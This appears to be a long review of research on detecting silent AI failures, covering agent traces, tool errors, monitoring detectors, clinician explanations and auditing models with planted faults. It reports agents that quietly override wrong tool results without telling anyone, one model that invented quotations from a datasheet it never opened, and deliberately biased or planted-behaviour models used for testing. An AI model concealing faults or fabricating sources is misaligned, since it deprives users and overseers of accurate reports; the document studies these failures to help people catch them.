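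In self-driving research, the model produces written reasoning that people can read and a planned path that the car follows. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared a driving model before and after further training on 200 samples. The path often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse, so an engineer can't judge the path by how sensible the reasoning sounds. *Do What You Say* (2025) makes a similar point about robots, which can move toward a different goal from the one in their written plan.

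One remedy is to make the answer a person reads depend on the output that only the next program reads. In *SciEGQA* (2025), one model marks areas of an image and a second model answers the question from those areas. Models that marked more accurately also led to more correct answers, with a correlation of 0.98. This compares averages across models, so a single answer may not reveal bad marks. A microscopy program could similarly report the number of points as its count of mitochondria. A scientist who saw a count of "1" beside a crowded image would then have a reason to check the points.

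### Checking images that nobody has annotated

The dashboard can score only images in which somebody has already outlined the mitochondria or at least marked their centres, and routine images have no such annotations. A laboratory can therefore use it to decide whether to trust a model, but not to check the points on a new image. Scores on public collections also may not predict how accurate a model will be on a laboratory's own images. In the companion paper, a version of Qwen3-VL trained to point hit 72% of the mitochondria in the test images from three public collections, but only 46% in images of a fly larva from a source it had not trained on. A laboratory would need to annotate a random sample of its own images, much as lawyers sample their own discard pile.

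It can also check new images without annotations. The simplest way is to draw the points on the image and show them to the scientist with the answer. Most regions contain only two or three mitochondria, so an expert could probably check a region in seconds, but not thousands of regions.

Software could look for contradictions between the two outputs. In one of Mohinta and Cardona's examples, the model correctly answered a question about whether mitochondria were present in a region that contained three, then returned no points. A simple rule could flag that case, or an answer of "four" with only three points, without knowing where the mitochondria are. It would not flag a correct answer of "three" with three points that are all in the wrong place.

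## AI agents: finding the failed step in the record of a run

An *AI agent* is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses a tool, such as a calculator or a database search, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it writes an answer. Each result becomes input to the next step, much as the model's points did for the outlining program in microscopy. A run can have dozens of steps, but the user normally reads only the last one. If a tool returns something wrong or incomplete partway through, the agent can still finish with a fluent answer and no error message.

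Developers look for the fault in the run's *trace*, the step-by-step record of messages, tool calls and tool outputs. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) collected traces in a format already used for ordinary software that runs across many computers. The trace lists each tool or model call under the agent that made it, so a reviewer can work back from a number in the answer to the call that supplied it. Nobody could do this with Odom & Barlow's mail server because it kept no logs. Pathak and colleagues list several ways a run can go wrong without an error code. The agent may pick an irrelevant tool, call the same one repeatedly, lose information when it hands work to another agent, or leave out part of what the user asked for.

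### A calculator that returned 5 for 2 × 3

Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents arithmetic word problems and a rigged calculator. Each time an agent used it, there was a 15% chance of a wrong result, usually one or two away from the right number or with two digits swapped. The instructions told the agents to use the calculator but didn't warn them about it. One run, by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, included these steps:

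1. The agent asks the calculator for 2 × 3.
2. The calculator returns 5.
3. The agent carries on with 6. It doesn't repeat the calculation or mention that the result was wrong.
4. The agent gives the correct final answer.

The user gets the right answer, but nobody has been told that the calculator is broken, and the next question may involve a sum that the model can't do without it. A score based only on final answers counts the run as a success.

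The researchers built a viewer for such runs. The top of its overview shows each model's accuracy and how often the model recovered from a fault or passed one on. The overview also has a card for each run. Four letters on the card, green for yes and red for no, show whether the agent recovered from a fault, whether it re-checked the tool, whether the fault mattered to the answer, and whether the answer was correct. A coloured strip shows the steps, with wider blocks for those that took longer. Another view lines up the runs by question and model, so a reviewer can spot a question that caused trouble for several models. A plain text summary lists the runs most worth opening.

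Clicking on a card opens that run and shows the question, the agent's written thoughts, and every tool call and returned value. In the example, the reviewer sees that the calculator returned 5 where the true value was 6, and that the next step has a "silent override" flag. The automatic labels indicate that the agent recovered but did not verify. A reviewer who disagrees can change any label, and the viewer keeps the original beside the correction, as MEGAnno+ does for text labels.

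The viewer can display the true value only because the researchers corrupted the calculator themselves and recorded what it should have returned. In an ordinary trace, the reviewer would see a 5 followed by a 6 and have to notice the mismatch. Adeniji and colleagues did not test whether people find more failures with the viewer than by reading the trace as plain text.

### When the agent cannot do the sum itself

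Across eight models, with up to 1,000 runs each, the agent quietly replaced the wrong value in 10% to 85% of the faults whose outcome the software could determine, depending on the model. The share for Claude Opus 4.8 was 57%. These shares are approximate because the software looks for phrases that suggest the agent noticed the error, and some models don't return their reasoning. Whether written reasoning reflects what a model actually computed is a separate problem. Llama-3.1-70B replaced wrong values less often. It never repeated a calculation and used the wrong value 63% of the time. It answered 77% of the problems correctly when its first calculator result was right and 24% when it was wrong.

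The researchers then gave five of the models a chemistry task. The agents had to look up the energies of molecules in a small database and use the same calculator to combine them. The lookups could now be wrong too.

| Same five models | Arithmetic | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Used a wrong calculator result | 184 of 1,702 (11%) | 164 of 260 (63%) |
| Repeated the faulty calculation | 774 of 1,835 (42%) | 0 of 278 |
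| Used a wrong looked-up value | – | 681 of 702 (97%) |
| Repeated the faulty lookup | – | 2 of 718 |

When the first lookup was wrong, accuracy fell to between 2% and 4% for every model. The two calculator columns aren't strictly comparable, because the chemistry numbers were longer and most of their errors were shifts of 5% rather than of one or two, so Adeniji and colleagues claim only the direction of the change. Still, a developer who had tested these agents on arithmetic would have badly overestimated how often they check their tools.

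Neither the model nor a human reading the trace can tell from the number alone whether an energy such as −46.2465 electronvolts is correct. The failed step is in the record, but it looks like the others. To find it, the reviewer would have to look up the molecule in another source, just as a clinician needs the audio to catch a sentence that speech recognition invented.

Traces are more useful when the fault leaves visible evidence. On the chemistry questions without planted errors, a small model called gpt-oss-20b scored only 52%. Its traces showed that the server often failed to recognise the model's tool calls and returned them as text instead of running them. The model scored 97% on the runs that the server handled properly. Someone who saw only the scores might have replaced the model instead of fixing the server.

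### Failures that begin before the agent sees anything

The calculator errors were artificial. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for real errors in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific databases and programs that agents can use. An agent usually reaches a database through two layers. The database's operator provides an API, an interface for other software, and someone else writes a *wrapper*, code that passes the agent's request to the API and returns the response.

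The researchers compared the websites, manuals and interfaces of 15 tools to find places where information might get lost. They wrote test questions for each suspected gap and gave them to an agent. Two of the researchers checked the results by hand and confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases. Of these failures, 52 occurred in the API and 25 in the wrapper. Most of the rest came from the databases themselves or from the agent's interpretation.

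- **API:** The website of AMPSphere, a database of small proteins that may kill microbes, gives the probability that each protein is active against microbes and the probability that it destroys red blood cells. The API leaves out both.
- **Wrapper:** ClinVar collects laboratories' judgements on genetic variants. Its API marks which submissions count towards the overall classification, but the wrapper drops the mark, so the agent can't tell them apart.
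- **Agent:** ChIP-Atlas gives scores calculated as −10 × log₁₀(Q), where Q is a measure of statistical significance. A score of 50 therefore means Q = 0.00001. The agent described the score as a general level of confidence.

The agent usually told the user when a tool refused access or was unavailable, but often did not mention that a list might be cut short. Singh and colleagues call the result "silent amplification". An API might return only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent then writes about "the records" as if it had them all.

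In 77 of the 91 failures, the information was already missing when the agent received its result. A trace normally records what the wrapper gave the agent, so it would not show that anything was missing. If the wrapper dropped a field, a reviewer would also need the API's raw response to find the omission. If the API left the field out, only a comparison with the website would reveal it.

The researchers tested places where they already suspected a problem, so 91 in 198 is much higher than the failure rate a scientist would meet in ordinary use. They say in one account that they picked the 15 tools for their documented candidate failures, and in another that they picked them at random. They caution that the split between layers isn't representative, and agent errors may be more common in longer tasks that combine several tools.

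### Twenty-two incidents in one working system

Tests like these can't show how long a silent failure lasts in daily use. For *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) kept records of a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner's messaging apps. Over eight weeks, 22 incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, nearly all of which passed. A person discovered roughly 70% of the failures by noticing something odd in the output, such as a digest that seemed shallow or a report that hadn't arrived.

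In one incident, an error turned into a plausible answer. A nightly job collects points from about 290 notes and uses a language model to write an analysis of them.

1. A malformed character in one note cut short a request to the model, and the server replied with an error message.
2. The job wrote its error messages to the same channel as its data, so the error text ended up in the file where the points from the notes belonged.
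3. The model, asked to find themes in this file, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)
4. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as a routine report.

Wu divides the causes of such incidents into a trigger, something that spreads the error, and something that hides it. The malformed character was the trigger, and fixing only that would have left the job vulnerable to the next unexpected error. The most effective repair changed one line so that error messages went to a separate channel. A reviewer of this trace would need to look well before the last step, because the model that wrote the false analysis had correctly followed its instructions using the text it received.

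The study covers one system with one human operator, who was probably more attentive than most users. It excludes failures that the automated tests caught, because those never became silent incidents. The tests would therefore look poor however many failures they detected. More importantly, the study omits any failures that nobody had noticed by the end, and these may have lasted longest. The operator and an AI collaborator classified the incidents without an independent check, and the AI also helped write the paper.

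Wu also examined whether the 827 checks could have prevented the first 15 incidents. The checks that existed at the time would not have fully caught any of them in advance, but those added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from happening again. Because the system misread its settings, 67 checks had been running an empty instruction for months and reporting success. Wu discovered this by deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have detected and seeing no alarm. Airport managers test screeners in the same way by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures.

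### Rules taken from the agent's own instructions

A busy system produces far more traces than anyone can read, so developers want software to pick out the runs and steps that deserve attention. One way is to check each trace against the rules in the agent's instructions. A customer-service agent, for example, might have to confirm a cancellation with the customer, or verify someone's identity before changing an account. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract such rules and then to check whether a trace follows them.

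In one example, a customer named Sophia suspects she has booked some flights twice. The agent finds two conflicting reservations and, once she agrees, cancels both. The database ends up in the correct state, so the benchmark gives the run a perfect score. AgentPex gives it 85 out of 100 because the agent wrote to Sophia and called a tool in the same message, offered an opinion on her itinerary, and never looked up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. Skipping that check could matter in practice, since a cancellation can fail without an error.

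AgentPex combines its checks with this formula:

total = the smaller of (lowest score on any critical check) and (weighted average of all checks)

A run therefore can't make up for failing a critical check by doing well on minor ones.

Sharma and colleagues ran the software on 424 traces of airline, retail and telecom agents built on three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 58 runs with a perfect benchmark score, and 48 of them broke at least one rule. Most of the violations were of the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. This model broke that rule in 128 of its 140 runs, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs must have broken it. A reviewer who opened every flagged run would mostly find this breach, which usually changes nothing for the customer. The breakdown by type of violation is more useful. In seven cases, agents using o4-mini, an OpenAI model, changed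 an account without verifying the customer's identity, a fault that did not occur with the other two models.

The method is weaker at finding runs that ended badly. AgentPex flagged 48% of the runs that the benchmark counted as failures, using the check on the agent's messages with a cut-off of 65 points. An error in the database often leaves no sign in the conversation, and checking a rule can't reveal a failure if the agent followed the rule but the tool returned a wrong value. Checking a trace takes over two minutes but costs about two cents, so money is unlikely to be the main limit. The researchers worry more about alert fatigue, where people stop reading warnings because so many are trivial.

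### Checking that the agent opened the document

A narrower check tests only whether the agent used the tools its task requires. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) developed one after a strange result at the chip maker Infineon, where agents extract figures from the datasheets of electronic parts. One model gave correct figures without ever opening the datasheet, and supported them with invented quotations from it.

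The developers used the trace to find the cause. They had required a set output format to keep the layout of answers consistent. Most servers applied this format only to the final answer, but the server running this model applied it from the first character, which blocked the text that begins a tool call. The model could not open the datasheet and filled in the form anyway. The developers then had the agent submit its answer through a tool instead, and it began to read the datasheets.

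Ye and Lin wrote two rules to catch similar cases. The first flags a run in which the agent never navigated the datasheet. The second flags a run in which the agent navigated it but never used the text search or the table reader, the tools it would need for a second look. Neither rule uses the answer itself. The rules raised no false alarms on 207 ordinary runs with correct answers and caught all 50 runs with planted faults.

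Ye and Lin point out that the second result is weak evidence, because they planted the faults by removing exactly the tools whose use the rules check, so the rules were almost certain to catch them. The first result is somewhat more informative, but the 207 runs covered only 25 different questions, and the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 11% per question.

Neither rule flags a wrong answer if the agent has called the right tools. In a harder test of 100 further runs, the agents could use all their tools, but the tools returned either nothing or text from the wrong datasheet. The agents declined to answer or failed to finish in 92 runs and gave a wrong answer in eight. Six of the eight answers came from the wrong datasheet. A different check, in which software searches the right datasheet for the text the agent quoted, would have flagged all six. It would also have flagged five runs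 in which the agent had properly declined to answer. The check uses the same idea as linking a medical note to the recording.

The rules have not yet caught anything in real use. In the company's pilot, 17 of 126 jobs had the necessary logging. Only 14 of those could have triggered a flag, and none did. A person had found the original failure by reading a trace.

### Detectors that need no labelled failures

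Both methods require somebody to say in advance what a good run includes. Another approach is to collect runs known to be successful and flag other runs that look different from them. This doesn't require labelled examples of failure, which most organisations don't have.

Pathak and colleagues tried this on two systems of cooperating agents, one for stock market questions and one for research and writing. They described each trace with 16 features, including the number of steps, the time taken and the amount of text processed. A detector that learned only from normal runs correctly classified 96% of the stock market traces and 90% of the others. But the researchers had labelled a run abnormal if it called any agent or tool more than once, if its trace contained an error status, or if it left the path an expert expected. The number of tool calls was among the features that most influenced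 the detector, so the detector was partly recovering their own definition of abnormal. A run with an error status also isn't really a silent failure. The failures the detector missed tended to be short runs that left the expected path without any loops or errors, which a person would also be least likely to suspect.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, recorded thousands of numbers describing the model's internal activity at each step, just before the agent acted. They measured how many standard deviations each number lay from its average in successful runs and combined these distances into one score for the step. They gave each run the score of its most unusual step.

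The detector, which uses internal activity, was tested on 660 runs by airline and retail agents. When one failed run and one successful run are picked at random, it gives the failed run the higher score 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Counting the steps achieves 72%, because failed runs tend to be longer. For the most silent failures, in which no tool had reported an error, the detector's figure falls to 62%.

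A detector of this quality still produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. If the developers accept alarms on 10% of good runs, the published precision figures imply that the detector catches about 63% of the failures.

| In 1,000 runs | 5% of runs fail | 1% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 50 | 10 |
| Failed runs flagged | 32 | 6 |
| Good runs flagged | 95 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are real failures | 25% | 6% |

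Reading the 127 flagged runs in the first column would turn up 32 failures, while 127 runs picked at random would contain about six. But 18 failures would remain among the unflagged runs, which nobody would read. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the score to decide which runs people read first, and keeping the alerts on file so that nobody can quietly filter them out. Reading a random sample of the unflagged runs would also help, because it would show roughly how many failures the score missed. Lawyers sample the documents they discard for the same reason.

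### Many failed runs have no single failed step

Software can also suggest which step of a failed run a reviewer should look at. The reported accuracy of published methods is often respectable, but Naagarajan and Streif found that always choosing the last step, without reading the record, was more accurate on several of their test sets. This rule was right 67% to 96% of the time on the sets where agents mostly failed by giving up. On the retail runs, it scored 96%, while choosing the step with the most unusual internal activity scored 12%.

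The reason is how the researchers labelled the data. They replayed each run on a fresh copy of the database and looked for the decisive step, which is the first change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. A run in which the agent cancels the wrong ticket has such a step, but a run in which it hands the customer to a human too early does not, because nothing the agent did was irreversible. For runs without a decisive step, the researchers labelled the point at which the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Only 66 of 596 failures had a decisive step that replay could confirm, and on those the last-step rule did little better than guessing.

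So when a tool highlights one step as the failure, there may be no definite correct step to highlight. In another collection, 81% of 143 traces had more than one marked error. When an agent gives up, it helps a developer to know what the agent should have done next, and a reviewer may need to read back through the run to see when the agent still had the information to continue.

### How well automated reading agrees with people

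The studies that checked their software against human readers had mixed results, partly because the readers also disagree with each other. In the study by Adeniji and colleagues, one author reviewed 81 runs to see whether the agent had really re-checked its tool, and agreed with the automatic label 83% of the time. However, the reviewer found a genuine check in only six runs, so labelling every run "no check" would have produced 93% agreement. Twelve of the 14 disagreements arose because the software counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was only stuck in a loop.

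The reviewer could see the automatic labels and, for 67 of the 90 runs reviewed, approved all of them in one step. This risks automation bias, so the researchers also gave 40 randomly chosen runs to two people who saw no labels. One agreed with the software on 31 runs and the other on 27, and they agreed with each other on 30. On single faults, the two agreed in 32 of 35 cases about which value the agent had carried forward, but in only 24 of 42 about whether it had replaced the value quietly. It seems that people can reliably identify what happened at a step, but need a much tighter definition to agree on whether it counts as checking or as silence.

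Ye and Lin had an annotator label 27 runs without knowing the software's answers. A set of fixed rules for assigning blame matched the annotator's labels on 24. The rules caught only three of the six runs that the annotator considered faulty, so agreement looks high mainly because most runs were clean.

Both of these tests concern fixed rules. Language models that read traces do well when the answer is written down. Sharma and colleagues had people inspect 13 violations that AgentPex had reported in telecom runs, and all 13 were genuine. With only 13 cases, up to about a fifth of AgentPex's reports could still be wrong. The reviewers also saw its verdicts before giving their own. Two other language models agreed with human judgements 98% of the time on whether an extracted rule appeared in the agent's instructions.

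Language models do much worse when they have to infer whether the task succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif asked a model to judge their 660 runs, and it called 99% of them failures. About 90% had failed, so most of its verdicts were correct, but they did little to separate failures from successes. Its stated probabilities ranked the runs no better than chance. Success depended on the final state of the database, and a failed agent can end the conversation as politely as a successful one. The judge also did poorly at naming the failed step, partly because it defined that step differently than the researchers did. On one set of airline runs, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% after they explained that giving up counted as the decisive step, but always naming the last step scored 88%.

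An AI reviewer built into an agent system can also miss flaws. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) examined 1,030 runs in which agents wrote or repaired code with security risks. In 170 of them, the code passed its tests but had a security flaw that the researchers later confirmed. Some of the systems used a language model as a reviewer, which had not stopped these flaws. The study selected cases that got through, so it doesn't show how many flaws such reviewers catch.

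### A diagnosis that took sixty days

The longest failure in Wu's records persisted even though people knew there was a fault and were searching for it. The assistant's backups to an external drive were failing with a message that the operation was not permitted. Over several weeks, Wu and the AI collaborator tested and ruled out six explanations, including the drive's format, file ownership, a competing program and a loose connection.

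The cause was a privacy protection in macOS that prevents scheduled jobs from reading certain locations unless the owner grants them access. It had also blocked several of the commands used to gather evidence about the fault. Those commands returned nothing, and the diagnostic record listed their results as "normal/empty". Anyone who read the record would have concluded that no other program was using the drive and that no special permissions applied, but the commands had been unable to check.

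The answer was in the operating system's log, which listed each refusal and was not written by the backup job or the diagnostic commands. Wu then changed the commands to record error messages separately from results and to label refusals explicitly. Separating errors from results would also help in an agent's trace, where an empty search result can mean that the database has no matching record, that the wrapper dropped a matching record, or that the search never ran.

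## Explanations and model internals: whether they help people find the fault

Wu already knew that the backups were failing before checking the operating system's log, but a doctor who reads an AI model's diagnosis usually has no such warning. Information about how a model reached its answer therefore has two separate uses: alerting an ordinary user that an answer is wrong, and helping a specialist find out why a model misbehaves.

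The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In 2022, researchers at the University of Michigan began testing whether clinicians could catch a biased model this way.

### A pneumonia model that looked at the bones

The clinicians' explanations were heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the parts of an X-ray that most affected the model's score. One simple way to make a heatmap, called occlusion sensitivity, works like this:

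1. The software runs the model on the whole X-ray and records the score, say 80 out of 100 for pneumonia.
2. It covers one small square of the image and runs the model again.
3. If the score falls to 35 with part of the left lung covered, that square gets a bright colour. If it falls only to 79 with a collarbone covered, that square stays dark.
4. It repeats this for every square and lays the colours over the X-ray.

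This method needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Other methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate how much each part of the image affects the score.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment, which Sarah Jabbour led. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each participant reviewed nine cases, according to MDedge: two without AI, six with a model's predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The Hospitalist reports that 226 participants, chosen at random, saw explanations with the predictions, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

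Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. Although pneumonia is a lung disease, this model's heatmaps highlighted bones, because low bone density is a sign of age.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was about 73%. The table shows the change in their accuracy with each model, in percentage points. The figure for the biased model with heatmaps comes from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

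| | Predictions only | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | about −9 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost. Clinicians who could see that the model was using the wrong part of the X-ray still did much worse than clinicians with no AI.

In Jabbour's view, the problem is that clinicians must both interpret the heatmap and understand what it implies about the model. To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician has to notice that the bright areas are bone, realise that the model must be using something other than signs of pneumonia, disregard its score, and then diagnose the patient unaided, whereas reading the score takes a second. Each clinician also saw at most six patients with AI predictions, too few to notice that the scores varied with patients' age.

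A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not how the model interpreted them. A model that misclassifies fluid from heart failure as pneumonia would highlight the lungs, so its map would look reasonable. The maps can also be inaccurate. The researcher Pranav Rajpurkar concludes from a comparison with human experts, described in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*, that such maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

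Heatmaps add little to readers' accuracy even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the further gain was not statistically significant.

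### Evidence against an output

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in their philosophical paper *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, call a user "epistemically dependent" on a system when the user has difficulty verifying its outputs independently. They propose designing systems that look for *defeaters*, information that reduces the user's reason to believe an output, and show them to the user. A rebutting defeater is separate evidence that the output is false. An undercutting defeater shows only that the output is poor evidence in this case.

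Their main example is the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. An operator had forgotten to reset the range on the ship's system, so it picked up a different plane at an Iranian base and labelled the airliner a military aircraft. A warning about the range would have been an undercutting defeater. The commercial flight schedule was a rebutting one, and the crew had a copy, but the papers scattered across the command centre when the ship turned sharply. Another screen showed that the airliner was climbing, not descending to attack, but that screen was too far from the one the operators were watching.

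A formula that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp take from the philosopher Matthew Kotzen makes undercutting more precise. The support that evidence E gives to a hypothesis H is:

support = log [probability of E if H is true ÷ probability of E if H is false]

Suppose a model flags 90% of patients who have pneumonia and 10% of those who don't. A flag then multiplies the odds of pneumonia by nine, which raises a 30% chance to 79%. But if the model flags everyone over 80, an 82-year-old will be flagged with or without pneumonia, so the flag leaves the chance at 30%. A clinician who learns this should ignore the flag, but still doesn't know whether the patient has pneumonia.

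Buijsman and Veluwenkamp list five reasons why an output may be wrong and suggest defeaters for most of them.

| Reason for the error | Possible defeater |
|---|---|
| The model is not fully accurate | A heatmap shows that the label "cat" rests on pixels of grass |
| The world has changed since training | A warning that this case is unlike the training data |
| The model lacks relevant information | A job seeker reports skills that the form did not ask about |
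| The model is biased | The result changes when only the person's gender changes |
| The model relies on a meaningless correlation | Research showing that faces do not reveal criminality |

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp apply the list to the Dutch tax agency, whose algorithm wrongly marked many people with dual nationality as possible benefit fraudsters. In the first stage of the check, officials saw only whether an application was suspicious. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp would also have told officials when changing the applicant's nationality would change the result, and when other records showed that the applicant had lived at the stated address and paid taxes for years. They count both as rebutting defeaters. The records fit that category, but by their own definition the nationality test looks more like an undercutting defeater, because it shows that the algorithm is unreliable without showing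 whether the applicant is honest.

The Michigan experiment is a hard test for their proposal. Heatmaps are one of the defeaters they recommend, and the biased model's heatmaps pointed to a real fault. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, the clinicians had the defeater on the same screen as the prediction, but it barely helped. One possible defence is that a heatmap highlighting bones isn't a defeater for someone who doesn't understand what it implies. A sentence such as "this model gives nearly every patient over 80 a high pneumonia score" would leave less to work out. But someone has to discover the bias before writing that sentence, and a hospital that knew of it would do better to repair or withdraw the model.

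### Withholding the wrong predictions

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested a much plainer signal in a follow-up experiment, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They recruited 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with respiratory failure. One group saw all of the model's predictions. For the other group, the software replaced wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The software could hide every wrong prediction because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. To make it slightly less perfect, they had it hide some correct predictions too, which made up about 11% of all those withheld.

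The table covers only the diagnoses the software picked out for withholding, nearly all of which the model had got wrong.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI but did not reduce missed ones. The overall shortfall, 55% against 62%, could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction about a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it. Every clinician in this group had been required to tick a box beforehand confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient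 has the condition". Odom & Barlow's lawyers seem to have drawn a similar conclusion from their quiet inbox.

Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool, but by only 2 points among those who had. Experience may help, although the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare these groups. Software in a real hospital could not identify which of its predictions were wrong, so the results there would probably be worse.

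### Explanations that readers can check

Written explanations have had better results in some recent experiments. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone saw an AI's answers, six right and four wrong. The participants were in four groups of 20, and three of the groups also saw something extra.

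| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted its right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The people who read the AI's explanations corrected 38 of its 80 wrong answers, compared with 22 of 80 in the group that saw only the answers. They were the only group to do better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. About two thirds of their 24-point accuracy advantage over the answers-only group came from accepting more right answers, and a third from correcting more wrong ones. The study reports the same test statistic for accuracy and error correction, so one may be a copying mistake.

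Participants still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. They probably noticed more errors than they corrected, because rejecting the AI's answer and then choosing another wrong one did not count as a correction.

The AI's explanations did not help people correct its mistakes on visual puzzles in which they chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. People who read the explanations accepted 84% of the AI's right answers and corrected only 16% of its wrong ones, the lowest rate of any group. People who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, though the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

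In another experiment with these puzzles, 27 people answered three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. After they saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37% to 50%, while their confidence fell from 3.7 to 3.6 on a five-point scale. The explanation raised their confidence to 3.8 but did not improve their accuracy, which was 49%.

A likely reason for the difference is that a logic question and its explanation are both in words, so a reader can compare each step with the question. With a puzzle, the reader has to match phrases such as "the shapes rotate" to a picture. The experiments also used different AI models, which may explain part of the difference.

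The results for fact-checking fall somewhere in between. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people judged claims with help from an AI that quoted the relevant evidence and said how it supported the verdict or affected the AI's certainty. Earlier studies had found that general summaries used as explanations could persuade people of false conclusions. The evidence-based explanations did not make people follow wrong advice more often than people who saw no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, gives p = 0.307 for this comparison, with about 200 participants. One participant wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic", but on average the explanations did not reduce reliance on wrong advice.

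The effect of an explanation also depends on the reader's experience with AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where a person's first choice differed from the AI's suggestion and the suggestion was wrong. With a text explanation, people with no AI experience switched to the wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with some. With bar charts, the experienced group switched 59.0% of the time. A company that tests explanations only on its own engineers could easily pick a format that misleads its customers.

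*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right. It argues for measuring whether a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The explanations of the logic questions did well by that standard because people accepted more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones. Asking people only whether they trusted the AI or found it clear could not have shown this.

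### The layout of the reasoning

Layout can make written reasoning easier to check. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 students ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems, with each student using one of four layouts. Nine solutions contained an error, each of a different kind, such as a missing step or a wrong unit conversion. Students judged each solution right or wrong and, if they thought it was wrong, named the faulty step.

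| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Lines of simplified program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph linking each quantity to the next | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% in the first column of results, so those scores are less impressive than they look. Naming the faulty step is much harder to do by guessing, and students did so correctly 19 percentage points more often with the graph than with plain text. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in accuracy among the three new layouts. All three layouts also added a summary of the problem and gave each quantity its own colour, which may explain part of the graph's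 advantage over plain text.

The students knew they were looking for errors, and almost every solution contained one. People who rarely encounter errors would probably miss a larger share of them, as passport officers and airport screeners do. The experiment also had no group that saw only the final answers, so it shows which layout of the reasoning works best, but not how much seeing the reasoning helps.

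### Auditors looking for a planted behaviour

An auditor who suspects that a model is faulty can run tests that the Michigan clinicians could not. To test the pneumonia model for age bias, for example, the auditor could compare its scores for patients with similar lungs but different ages. Clinicians see patients one at a time, and this fault is visible only across many patients.

To measure how well auditors find faults, researchers train a model to have a specific fault and ask an auditor who doesn't know what it is to find it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Auditors' tools are either *black-box*, using only the model's inputs and outputs, or *white-box*, reading its internals, such as the numerical activity between its layers.

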